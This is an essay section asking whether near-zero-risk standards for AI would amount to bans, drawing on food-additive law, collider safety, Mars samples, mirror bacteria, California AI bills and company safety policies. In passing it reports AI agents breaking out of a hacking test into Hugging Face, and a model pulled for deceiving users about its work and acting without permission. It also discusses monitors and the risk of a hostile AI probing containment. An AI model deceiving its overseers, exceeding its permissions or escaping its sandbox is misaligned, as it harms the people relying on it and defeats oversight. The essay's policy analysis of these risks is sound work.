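Other technologies have faced demands for near-zero risk, though optimists often assume that none has. The US Congress demanded it for food additives that cause cancer. Scientists and space agencies have asked for something close to it from particle colliders, missions that bring rocks back from Mars, and anyone who wants to create a certain kind of bacterium. Some of these projects went ahead, but in other cases the requirement amounted to a ban.

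### The Delaney Clause

A 1958 law on food additives contains a sentence named after Representative James Delaney. It says that no additive is safe if it causes cancer when people or animals eat it. A 1960 law applied almost the same words to dyes in food, drugs and cosmetics. Both rules apply regardless of the size of the risk or the benefits of the substance.

The clause still leaves a route to failure, because it applies only once a test has found cancer, and tests can miss chemicals that cause it. If a chemical gives tumours to 2% of rats, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 rats in a test will get one. Companies could therefore meet the rule whenever their tests found no cancer.

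Congress had reasons for being so rigid. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told members that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, and that the government would ask for more discretion if the science improved. They also thought they were giving up very little. Delaney said dyes had no value "except so-called eye appeal".

By 1986 the FDA thought the science had improved. It approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that cause cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk to users at one in 19 billion at worst for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all 240 million Americans at the time had faced those risks, the orange dye would have caused 0.013 cancers on average and the red about 27.

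The campaign group Public Citizen sued and won in the D.C. Circuit (*Public Citizen v. Young*, 1987). The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They cited an industry calculation that eating one peanut containing the permitted amount of a natural mould poison every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk. But they held, "with some reluctance", that Congress had allowed no exception.

The clause could also make people less safe. A manufacturer who can't use a dye with a one in 20 million risk of cancer may switch to one that is poisonous in some other way and carries a one in 10 million risk. The clause covers only cancer, so the more dangerous dye could be legal.

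The same conflict arose over pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed traces of four pesticides in processed food before anyone had evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it found that they did, but it kept the permissions because it considered the risk negligible. The EPA generally called a lifetime risk negligible if it was one in a million or less, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the clause allowed no exception for negligible risks.

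When the Supreme Court let that ruling stand, EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, a former head of the agency, feared that farmers would replace them with more harmful ones. But a spokesman for California farmers told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers could probably find other chemicals or methods for the uses in the court case, though they were nervous about what might come next.

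The ban also addressed only a small part of the cancer risk from pesticides in food. FoodReview cites a National Academy of Sciences study that attributed 20% of that estimated risk to processed foods. For raw foods, a separate law let the EPA weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks.

In 1996 Congress took pesticides out of the Delaney Clause, with no votes against. The new rule requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The FDA already used a similar phrase for other additives, and *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Regulation, 1985) pointed out that nobody had ever taken it to mean zero risk. In some ways the new rule was stricter, since the EPA now had to add up a person's exposure from food, water and the home, and allow an extra safety margin for children.

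The Delaney Clause still governs dyes. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and oral medicines because high doses cause thyroid tumours in male rats. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the agency says that these tumours have little relevance to humans and that studies found no such cancers in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. Rats could eat 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without the hormone changes that lead to the tumours. The highest human intake is 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, about 143 times less (the order gives 210). The FDA concluded that the dye met the standard of reasonable certainty of no harm, but that the agency had to revoke the approval anyway "as a matter of law". The change takes effect for food in January 2027 and for medicines a year later.

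The FDA had ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same kind of tumours. It took another 35 years to enforce the absolute rule against the dye in food, and did so only after campaign groups petitioned it.

### How better detection tightened the rule

The wording of the clause stayed the same while scientists got much better at finding carcinogens. In the cosmetic dye case, the industry counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, along with more than 500 substances that cause cancer in animals. It said the list now included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein, so a strict reading of the food clause would ban a healthy diet. The D.C. Circuit replied that the law separately exempts food ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, and that Congress would step in if necessary.

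More sensitive chemical tests can have the same effect. Congress let farmers give animals a cancer-causing drug as long as officially approved tests found no residue in the meat. Suppose the meat contains ten parts per billion of the drug. A test that can detect one part per million would miss it, but one that can detect one part per billion would find it. Switching to the more sensitive test would make it illegal for the farmer to use the drug, even though the meat is as safe as before. Because the FDA decides which test counts, it can avoid this by approving one that is only as sensitive as public health requires.

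An AI rule could have the same fault. If regulators banned every model in which testers had provoked dangerous behaviour, better testing would disqualify more models even as models became safer. Companies would also have a reason to test less thoroughly. A risk ceiling avoids part of this problem, because finding a tiny risk doesn't show that a model exceeds the ceiling.

### Particle colliders

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started, critics feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter.

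No law set a limit on this risk, but CERN asked a group of physicists to examine it. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Their main argument is that nature has already run the experiment, because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years:

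1. Each LHC proton was designed to carry seven trillion electronvolts of energy when it meets another head-on. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts for an equally violent collision.
2. About 250,000 cosmic rays with at least that much energy hit the Earth every second. Over 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²².
3. The LHC's two largest detectors expected about 10¹⁷ collisions each over their planned lifetime. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes.
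4. The Sun's surface is 10,000 times larger than the Earth's, so the Sun has survived about a billion.

This argument has a gap. Whatever a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC could create something slow enough to stay.

Ellis and colleagues replied that, on the standard theory of gravity, the LHC can't make black holes at all. If it did, physicists expect the black holes to evaporate at once, though no experiment has directly observed this. They also argued that any electrically charged black holes that didn't evaporate would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so cosmic rays would already have left billions of them there.

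That leaves black holes that are both stable and uncharged. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even these. If such black holes could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see old ones that have survived.

CERN's Scientific Policy Committee called this "proof" of safety. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, notes that the underlying physics paper ultimately relied on eight white dwarfs.

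### When the safety argument might be wrong

A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion is assuming that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, say that we should also count the chance that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that its argument has a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it does is also one in 1,000. The true probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

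Such mistakes aren't rare. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between one and ten in every 1,000 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may well be more careful, but they make mistakes too. A safety study for an earlier collider in New York put the strangelet risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

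After that collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When they corrected for this, they got a limit on the risk of less than one in a trillion per year, even lower than before. The flaw weakens the claim that the LHC is safe because the Earth still exists. It weakens the argument from white dwarfs much less, because we would still be here to notice if distant stars were missing.

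Ord and colleagues then worked out what the LHC's safety argument would have to achieve. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. To keep the overall probability of disaster below one in 100 million, the limit Stuart Russell proposes for AI, that chance would have to be below 0.01%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a number that low.

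*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who wrote the CERN report, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no one can be that sure of having made no mistake.

The weak point in this criticism is that nobody knows how to measure the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. An argument can be wrong while its conclusion is right, as the New York case suggests. The case for the LHC's safety also rested on several arguments. They share some physics, so they aren't fully independent, but a disaster would still require several of them to fail at once.

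Some readers complained that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody knows of a plausible way the pencil could do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The LHC was different because physicists had described specific ways it might be dangerous.

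CERN went ahead, and no court stopped it. CERN said it had excluded any danger, but it had not yet shown that the risk was low enough to meet the standard of Ord and colleagues. They accepted that more independent checking might do so.

### Rocks from Mars

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from material they bring back from space. Since the late 1990s, planners of missions to fetch rocks from Mars have worked to a limit of less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle 0.2 microns or more across.

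This limit applies to the chance of a leak, and a leaked particle would do harm only if it contained something alive that could survive on Earth and was dangerous. If the chance of that were one in 1,000, the risk of harm would be below one in a billion. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from MARS?* (2023), officials consider a hazard unlikely but have to plan for one. Rocks knocked off Mars by asteroid impacts have been landing on Earth throughout its history, but most spent a very long time exposed to radiation in space, so their record is less reassuring than that of cosmic rays.

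The limit became harder to meet as biologists learned more. The 0.2-micron size came from a 1999 estimate of the smallest possible living thing, but researchers then found microbes of 0.10 to 0.15 microns. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) therefore reconsidered the limit. European engineers later designed a container for particles of about 0.01 microns, with the same one-in-a-million probability.

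Nobody can test a container a million times, so engineers combine several barriers, as aircraft makers do. They also have to guard against a crash that would break every seal at once. NASA's design therefore used a capsule that could hit the ground safely without a parachute, because a parachute might fail to open.

International guidelines also require mission planners to "break the chain of contact" with Mars, so no exposed part that has touched Mars, or touched something else that has, may return to Earth. Officials must approve the mission again before the spacecraft leaves Mars and before it commits to re-entry. The European Science Foundation says such rules significantly affect a mission's design, engineering and cost.

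The National Academies' *Sample Containment and Biohazard Evaluation* warns that an overly prescriptive requirement for proving that the canister is sealed may be counterproductive. NASA's current standard, according to slides it presented in December 2025, lets missions instead make a case for safety based on the containment's design.

On Earth, scientists would study the rocks in a high-containment laboratory. The National Academies' *Mars Sample Return* (1997) recommends that no unsterilised material leave until rigorous tests find no biological hazard. Testing for a hazard is harder than checking a seal for leaks, because nobody knows what Martian life would look like. *Sample Return* (2026) describes a protocol for these tests and a statistical method for deciding when samples may be safe to release. Sterilising the samples first is simpler, but it assumes that standard methods, which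 work on life like ours, would also work on Martian life.

Nobody has yet shown that a mission can meet the limit. A 2023 review estimated that the American and European mission would cost $8 billion to $11 billion, and in January 2026 Congress stopped funding it in its existing form. Planetary protection was one of many reasons for the cost. The Apollo programme also shows the danger of relying on plans. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon, but only after they had opened their capsule's hatch in the Pacific and let air escape. This did no harm because the Moon has no life.

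### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody can make one yet, and in 2024 specialists thought it would take at least a decade.

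In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They argued that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them either. Mirror bacteria could still feed on nutrients that have no handedness. They might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

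The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They applied this even to bacteria with built-in safeguards meant to stop them surviving outside a laboratory, because safeguards can fail and people can remove them. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make the bacteria, but it doesn't require them to show that the risk is zero. Researchers can gather some of the evidence safely, for instance by testing how immune cells react to mirror proteins, which aren't alive. It is much harder to see how, without making a mirror bacterium, they could find out whether it would spread in the wild.

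For now, the proposal amounts to a conditional ban, and many of the people it affects support it. Several of the scientists who wrote it had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, and one of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, gave up her work towards one. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss what the limits should be.

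Most of the disagreement was about related research. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Some scientists wanted restrictions to begin earlier, for example at a mirror ribosome, which would let a cell build mirror proteins. Researchers who work on mirror molecules worried that this would stop useful projects because of a distant danger.

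### Which of these cases is AI like?

The physicists could defend the LHC because similar collisions had happened many times in nature. The Mars planners could design for a near-zero limit because they could seal the rocks in a container without first finding out whether the rocks were dangerous. Neither option is available for mirror bacteria, so the requirement works as a ban until somebody finds another kind of evidence.

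Superintelligence has no track record in nature. Billions of humans have lived without destroying the world, but humans can't copy themselves or think thousands of times faster than their neighbours. Humans are also a poor precedent because they have driven other species to extinction.

Optimists who cite the record of released AI models have to extrapolate from it to much more capable ones. The physicists faced the same problem with strangelets, since the LHC would reach higher energies than earlier colliders. They argued that higher energies make strangelets less likely, because the collisions are hotter and would melt a strangelet. An optimist would need a comparable reason to think that greater capability makes dangerous failures rarer.

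Isolation is more promising for some kinds of AI than for others. A system that only searches for mathematical proofs, which a separate program then checks, could do useful work with very little contact with the world. But most of the benefits people expect from AI require it to talk to them, write software or run equipment, whereas scientists can learn a great deal from a Martian rock without letting it out of the laboratory. AI is also harder to contain than a rock, because a hostile AI might look for gaps in its containment and someone could steal a copy over the internet.

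Advanced general-purpose AI therefore meets neither condition at present, and a near-zero rule for it would work much like the one for mirror bacteria. But biologists could accept the mirror bacteria rule fairly easily, because most found the danger plausible and few expected to lose much. Congress made a similar judgement about dyes when it decided that people could do without a few lipstick shades. AI researchers, however, disagree about how dangerous AI is, and many expect its benefits to be enormous.

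## Would such a standard amount to a ban on AI?

The objection's third premise is that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Dean Ball and Max Tegmark argued about this on the podcast Doom Debates in November 2025, while discussing the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement came from the Future of Life Institute, where Tegmark is president.

Ball first objected that a law against superintelligence would have to define it, and he thought any plausible definition would also cover systems that people want. He imagined an AI that solves the open problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences, and writes code and reasons about law better than any person. He expected one by about 2030 and saw no reason it had to be dangerous. In practice, he said, lawmakers would pick some future model, such as GPT-7, and forbid it because it seemed too scary.

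Tegmark answered that the law needn't mention superintelligence. It would list harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and companies would have to show that those harms were unlikely enough. Regulators would sort AI systems into classes, so a translation program would face almost no requirements and a system that designs DNA would face many. Controllable tools would stay legal, including self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Only the race to superintelligence would slow down noticeably, because "nobody would be able to make a safety case yet", and Tegmark said he would be content to wait 20 years.

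Tegmark accepts the third premise for superintelligence. His rule doesn't mention superintelligence but would ban it for now, and he wants that result. Ball therefore needed to show that the ban would extend to useful systems or that it could never end, and he argued both.

### How the ban might spread

A drug regulator evaluates each product for a few uses, but a general-purpose model can do almost anything, so Ball expected its regulator to acquire almost unlimited authority. He also expected voters to want job losses added to the list of harms, and professions threatened by AI to use the safety rules to keep it out of their fields.

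Ball offered a thought experiment in which the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support that law, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he expected all nine justices to clear a model like his GPT-7. But a panel of union representatives and other interested groups could refuse the same model if asked whether it might harm the economy.

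Tegmark agreed that the list of harms could become very political. He proposed starting with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system won't overthrow the US government. That would leave out job losses, at least at first. But even a single requirement can amount to a ban if its numerical threshold is strict enough.

Whether a risk ceiling works as a ban depends on how low the ceiling is and whose risk estimate the regulator believes. Asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years without further regulation, Ball said about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot. Spread evenly, that is one in 100,000 a year, which is 1,000 times Stuart Russell's ceiling for extinction risk. A regulator who used Russell's ceiling and believed Ball would still have to stop AI development. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence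 without regulation above 90%. On his estimate, unregulated superintelligence would fail every ceiling anyone has proposed, including Yudkowsky's 50%.

### Proving a negative

Ball also said that "you can't prove a negative". This is untrue in logic, since mathematicians have proved that there is no largest prime number. It is true of aircraft and other machines in the physical world, so it is a valid objection to a standard that requires proof that a system has no way to fail. But Tegmark was asking for a limit on the probability of harm.

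Ball made a better point about what developers could say instead. Engineers know how the alloy in a turbine blade fails, but nobody understands a neural network that well. Ball said he would support a test with an acceptable pass mark if someone devised one, and he thought AI companies would probably run it without a law requiring it.

Wilber Sean Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive such pass marks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then added up the increases in expected harm that AI causes. Suppose criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected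 harm rises to $300 million, an increase of $200 million. A regulator could limit that increase.

The method gave usable but uncertain figures for cyberattacks, based partly on assumptions that Anterola and colleagues chose for illustration. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. If a rule required numbers for both, a company could therefore complete the cyberattack half of its application but would have to wait for more research before completing the rest.

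### Building before testing

Ball argued that the ban might never end because nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. In his view, researchers have to build it, or at least large parts of it, in a constrained setting. If the law forbids that, they can't get the evidence needed to lift the ban. If the law exempts one approved group, that group has a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one.

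This helps to explain Ball's earlier remark that a call never to build superintelligence would have bothered him less than "until proven safe". Although "never" is stricter, people can sign it as a moral declaration. "Until proven safe" would require an institution to judge the evidence and a laboratory with permission to produce it, and Ball distrusts both. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet about "never". He also says that the Statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view the Statement would hardly affect AI development in that time. That reply has limited force against Ball, who told 80,000 Hours that he expected general superintelligence in five to ten years, or a little longer.

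Recent experience supports Ball on the need to build first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of employees used it, it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, which it could hardly have written without the model. It also improved its monitoring before restoring limited access.

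Drug law deals with the same difficulty by letting companies make an unapproved drug and test it on volunteers under supervision. A standard that applied only to the release of AI systems would leave similar room for research. But the Statement calls for a prohibition on *development*, so anyone who turned it into law would have to add an exemption for research or explain how scientists could reach a consensus without one.

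An exemption would be riskier for AI than for drugs, because a drug can't leave the trial by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says the incident showed why it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs its models. Testing a superintelligence could itself cause a disaster. Ball's point that testing requires building the system is therefore also a reason to worry about building it.

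The worry about monopoly is harder to answer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. She notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government buy so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. Her safeguards include a safety case before each stage, emergency pauses that technical staff can trigger, and a board of experts with legal power to refuse new models. These would make the project less reckless, but one government would still control the most powerful technology in the world.

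Ball would instead let standards develop from experience. He expects them to emerge over the next decade or more, possibly after superintelligence, and thinks regulators who write them earlier will make them unrealistic and burdensome. Early rules also last, and Ball's example is the FDA, whose trials measure average effects in large groups and so work poorly for cancers, which differ from patient to patient.

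Tegmark replied that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars but stops working when even one mistake is unacceptable, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb. Ball partly agreed, saying that if an AI model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most of the damage uncompensated. He preferred controls at physical bottlenecks, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Those controls would help against a terrorist who needs a laboratory, but would help less against an AI that can do its damage through computers.

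### California's attempt

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. Legislators changed its main test twice in seven months.

The first version of the bill let a developer declare before training that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to create a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage by cyberattack. Critics said nobody could exclude what strangers might do with a model, especially after modifying it. Jeremy Howard, who had argued in 2023 that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, said the bill would stifle open-source AI.

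Critics of the bill were probably right that few developers could honestly make the declaration. But the declaration, which contained the bill's strictest wording, only exempted developers from other duties. Without it, a developer could still train a model after securing it against theft, making sure it could be shut down and writing a safety plan, and could release it unless an unreasonable risk remained.

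By the summer, developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared this to holding makers of electric motors liable for whatever people do with them. He thought the manufacturers would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. His comparison fits a rule that makes developers liable for outcomes better than one that requires them to take precautions.

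In August legislators replaced "assurance" with "reasonable care", a legal standard for how a company acts. They also dropped a planned new regulator and the threat of perjury charges. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the matter. Much of the opposition continued after the change, so it can't have depended only on the standard being impossible to meet.

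Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it would miss small dangerous ones and put strict rules on harmless uses of large ones. He didn't say that developers would be unable to comply, and he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Ball opposed SB 1047 because, in early 2024, he wasn't convinced that more training of the same kind would produce a model able to help with biological weapons. He said a model capable of deliberate reasoning would change his mind. OpenAI released such a model, o1, in the month of the veto, and Ball later supported a narrower bill, SB 53.

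Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and must report serious incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Anterola and colleagues. It doesn't require approval before training or releasing a model, and it sets no maximum probability of harm. OpenAI (2026) responded by publishing a document that explains how its existing practices fit the law.

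SB 53 isn't a ban, since companies kept releasing more capable models after it took effect. But this is weak evidence about whether stricter laws would be bans, because SB 53 sets no safety threshold that a company could fail to meet. Ball prefers to learn from experience, which takes time. More than 15 months passed between the evidence that changed his mind and the day the law he supported took effect. That is fast for a legislature, but AI capabilities can change a great deal in 15 months.

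### The pledge Anthropic dropped

AI companies have also set conditions for halting their own development. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found such conditions in 8 of 12 published company policies.

The best-known standard of this kind was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which divided models into safety levels and required stronger safeguards at each level. According to the wording quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic had to pause training if its models improved faster than the safeguards. The standard was finite because the pause would end once the safeguards were ready. It was also looser than its reputation, since later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had already reached the same dangerous capability without them.

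Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model for safety reasons only if it also judged that it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave several reasons. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that competition had increased and that effective regulation was lacking. In its announcement (2026), it also said that one company might be unable to meet the old policy's higher requirements alone. In the new policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*).

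A careful company could raise the total risk of catastrophe by stopping work on AI. Suppose it has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and four careless companies have a 2% chance each. If these risks are independent, the total is 8.2%. If only the careful company stops, the total falls to 7.8%. But if the others had been copying its safety research, and their risk rises to 2.2% each without it, the total rises to 8.5%. If all five stop, the risk is zero. Anthropic's argument works only if the careful company has that much influence on the others. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, since it would justify continuing to build AI.

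Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In a LessWrong discussion, *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, as Ulysses' crew tied him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

The episode is better evidence against relying on voluntary pledges than against safety standards. Optimists can take it as evidence that a company acting alone cannot keep to even a finite standard. But the difficulty came from acting alone, and a law that bound every competitor would remove much of it.

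### The model OpenAI shelved

When OpenAI applied a standard in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

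On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls on developers to write structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning of a leading model. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so a safety case can succeed while some risk remains.

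The proposal would give several people the power to stop a run. Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the training team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a serious safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models.

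The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of internal test results. Mowshowitz quotes the details in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and turn it into later GPT-6 models.

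A finite standard had stopped one model without banning the technology. But OpenAI wrote and graded the tests itself. Sam Altman said the model wouldn't have been good for users, so the company also had a commercial reason to hold it back. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that failed the safety tests but that customers badly wanted.

In November OpenAI reported that it was using safety cases and reviewing models during research, use by its own staff and public release, and that this slowed its releases. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect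 the reasoning behind an attempt.

These are the kind of affirmative, testable statements Ball asked for a year earlier, and a current model could pass or fail each one. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Four kinds of restriction

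People use "ban" for four restrictions that differ mainly in how they end.

| Restriction | What ends it | Standard that produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nothing | A no-failure-route standard | Yampolskiy's view that nobody should build superintelligence |
| Conditional prohibition | Evidence that a stated condition holds | A risk ceiling, while nobody can show that a system meets it | The Statement on Superintelligence |
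| Ban on one class of system | A change in the rule, or a safety case for that class | A risk ceiling that only some systems exceed | Tegmark's plan, which leaves tools legal |
| Delay | More tests or repairs | Any standard the developer can meet with more work | OpenAI's two-week pause in training |

A reasonable-care standard produces delays but seldom anything more, because a developer can always take the precautions that a competent competitor would take. A benefit-risk standard can produce any of the last three, depending on how large the regulator thinks the danger is.

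One restriction can also turn into another. A conditional prohibition becomes permanent if only the forbidden research could satisfy the condition. Ball makes this complaint about the Statement. A ban on one class of systems spreads to others if regulators can't tell where the class begins. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The main measure would be perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight.

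Perplexity would be a poor boundary by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Models' ability to reason this way changed Ball's mind about catastrophic risk in 2024. OpenAI also proposes other tests, but leaves open who would enforce the limits.

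Many pessimists already accept that their standard amounts to a ban, so pointing this out doesn't refute them. The Statement calls for a "prohibition", and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Developers have begun to use similar language. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "unless and until it can be done safely", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Like the Statement, this conditional prohibition doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it.

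## Does the possibility of extinction justify a stricter standard?

Pessimists who accept that their standard would stop superintelligence for now still have to explain why AI should meet a stricter standard than a bridge. Their main answer is the size of the loss. A collapsing bridge kills at most a few hundred people, and engineers can then correct the design, but if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

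Some pessimists argue that the permitted risk should shrink as the possible death toll grows. Others point out that small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. A few treat extinction as an infinite loss that no benefit could outweigh.

### Counting expected deaths

The expected number of deaths is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction means 820,000 expected deaths. To keep the expected number below one, the risk has to be below about 1.2 in 10 billion.

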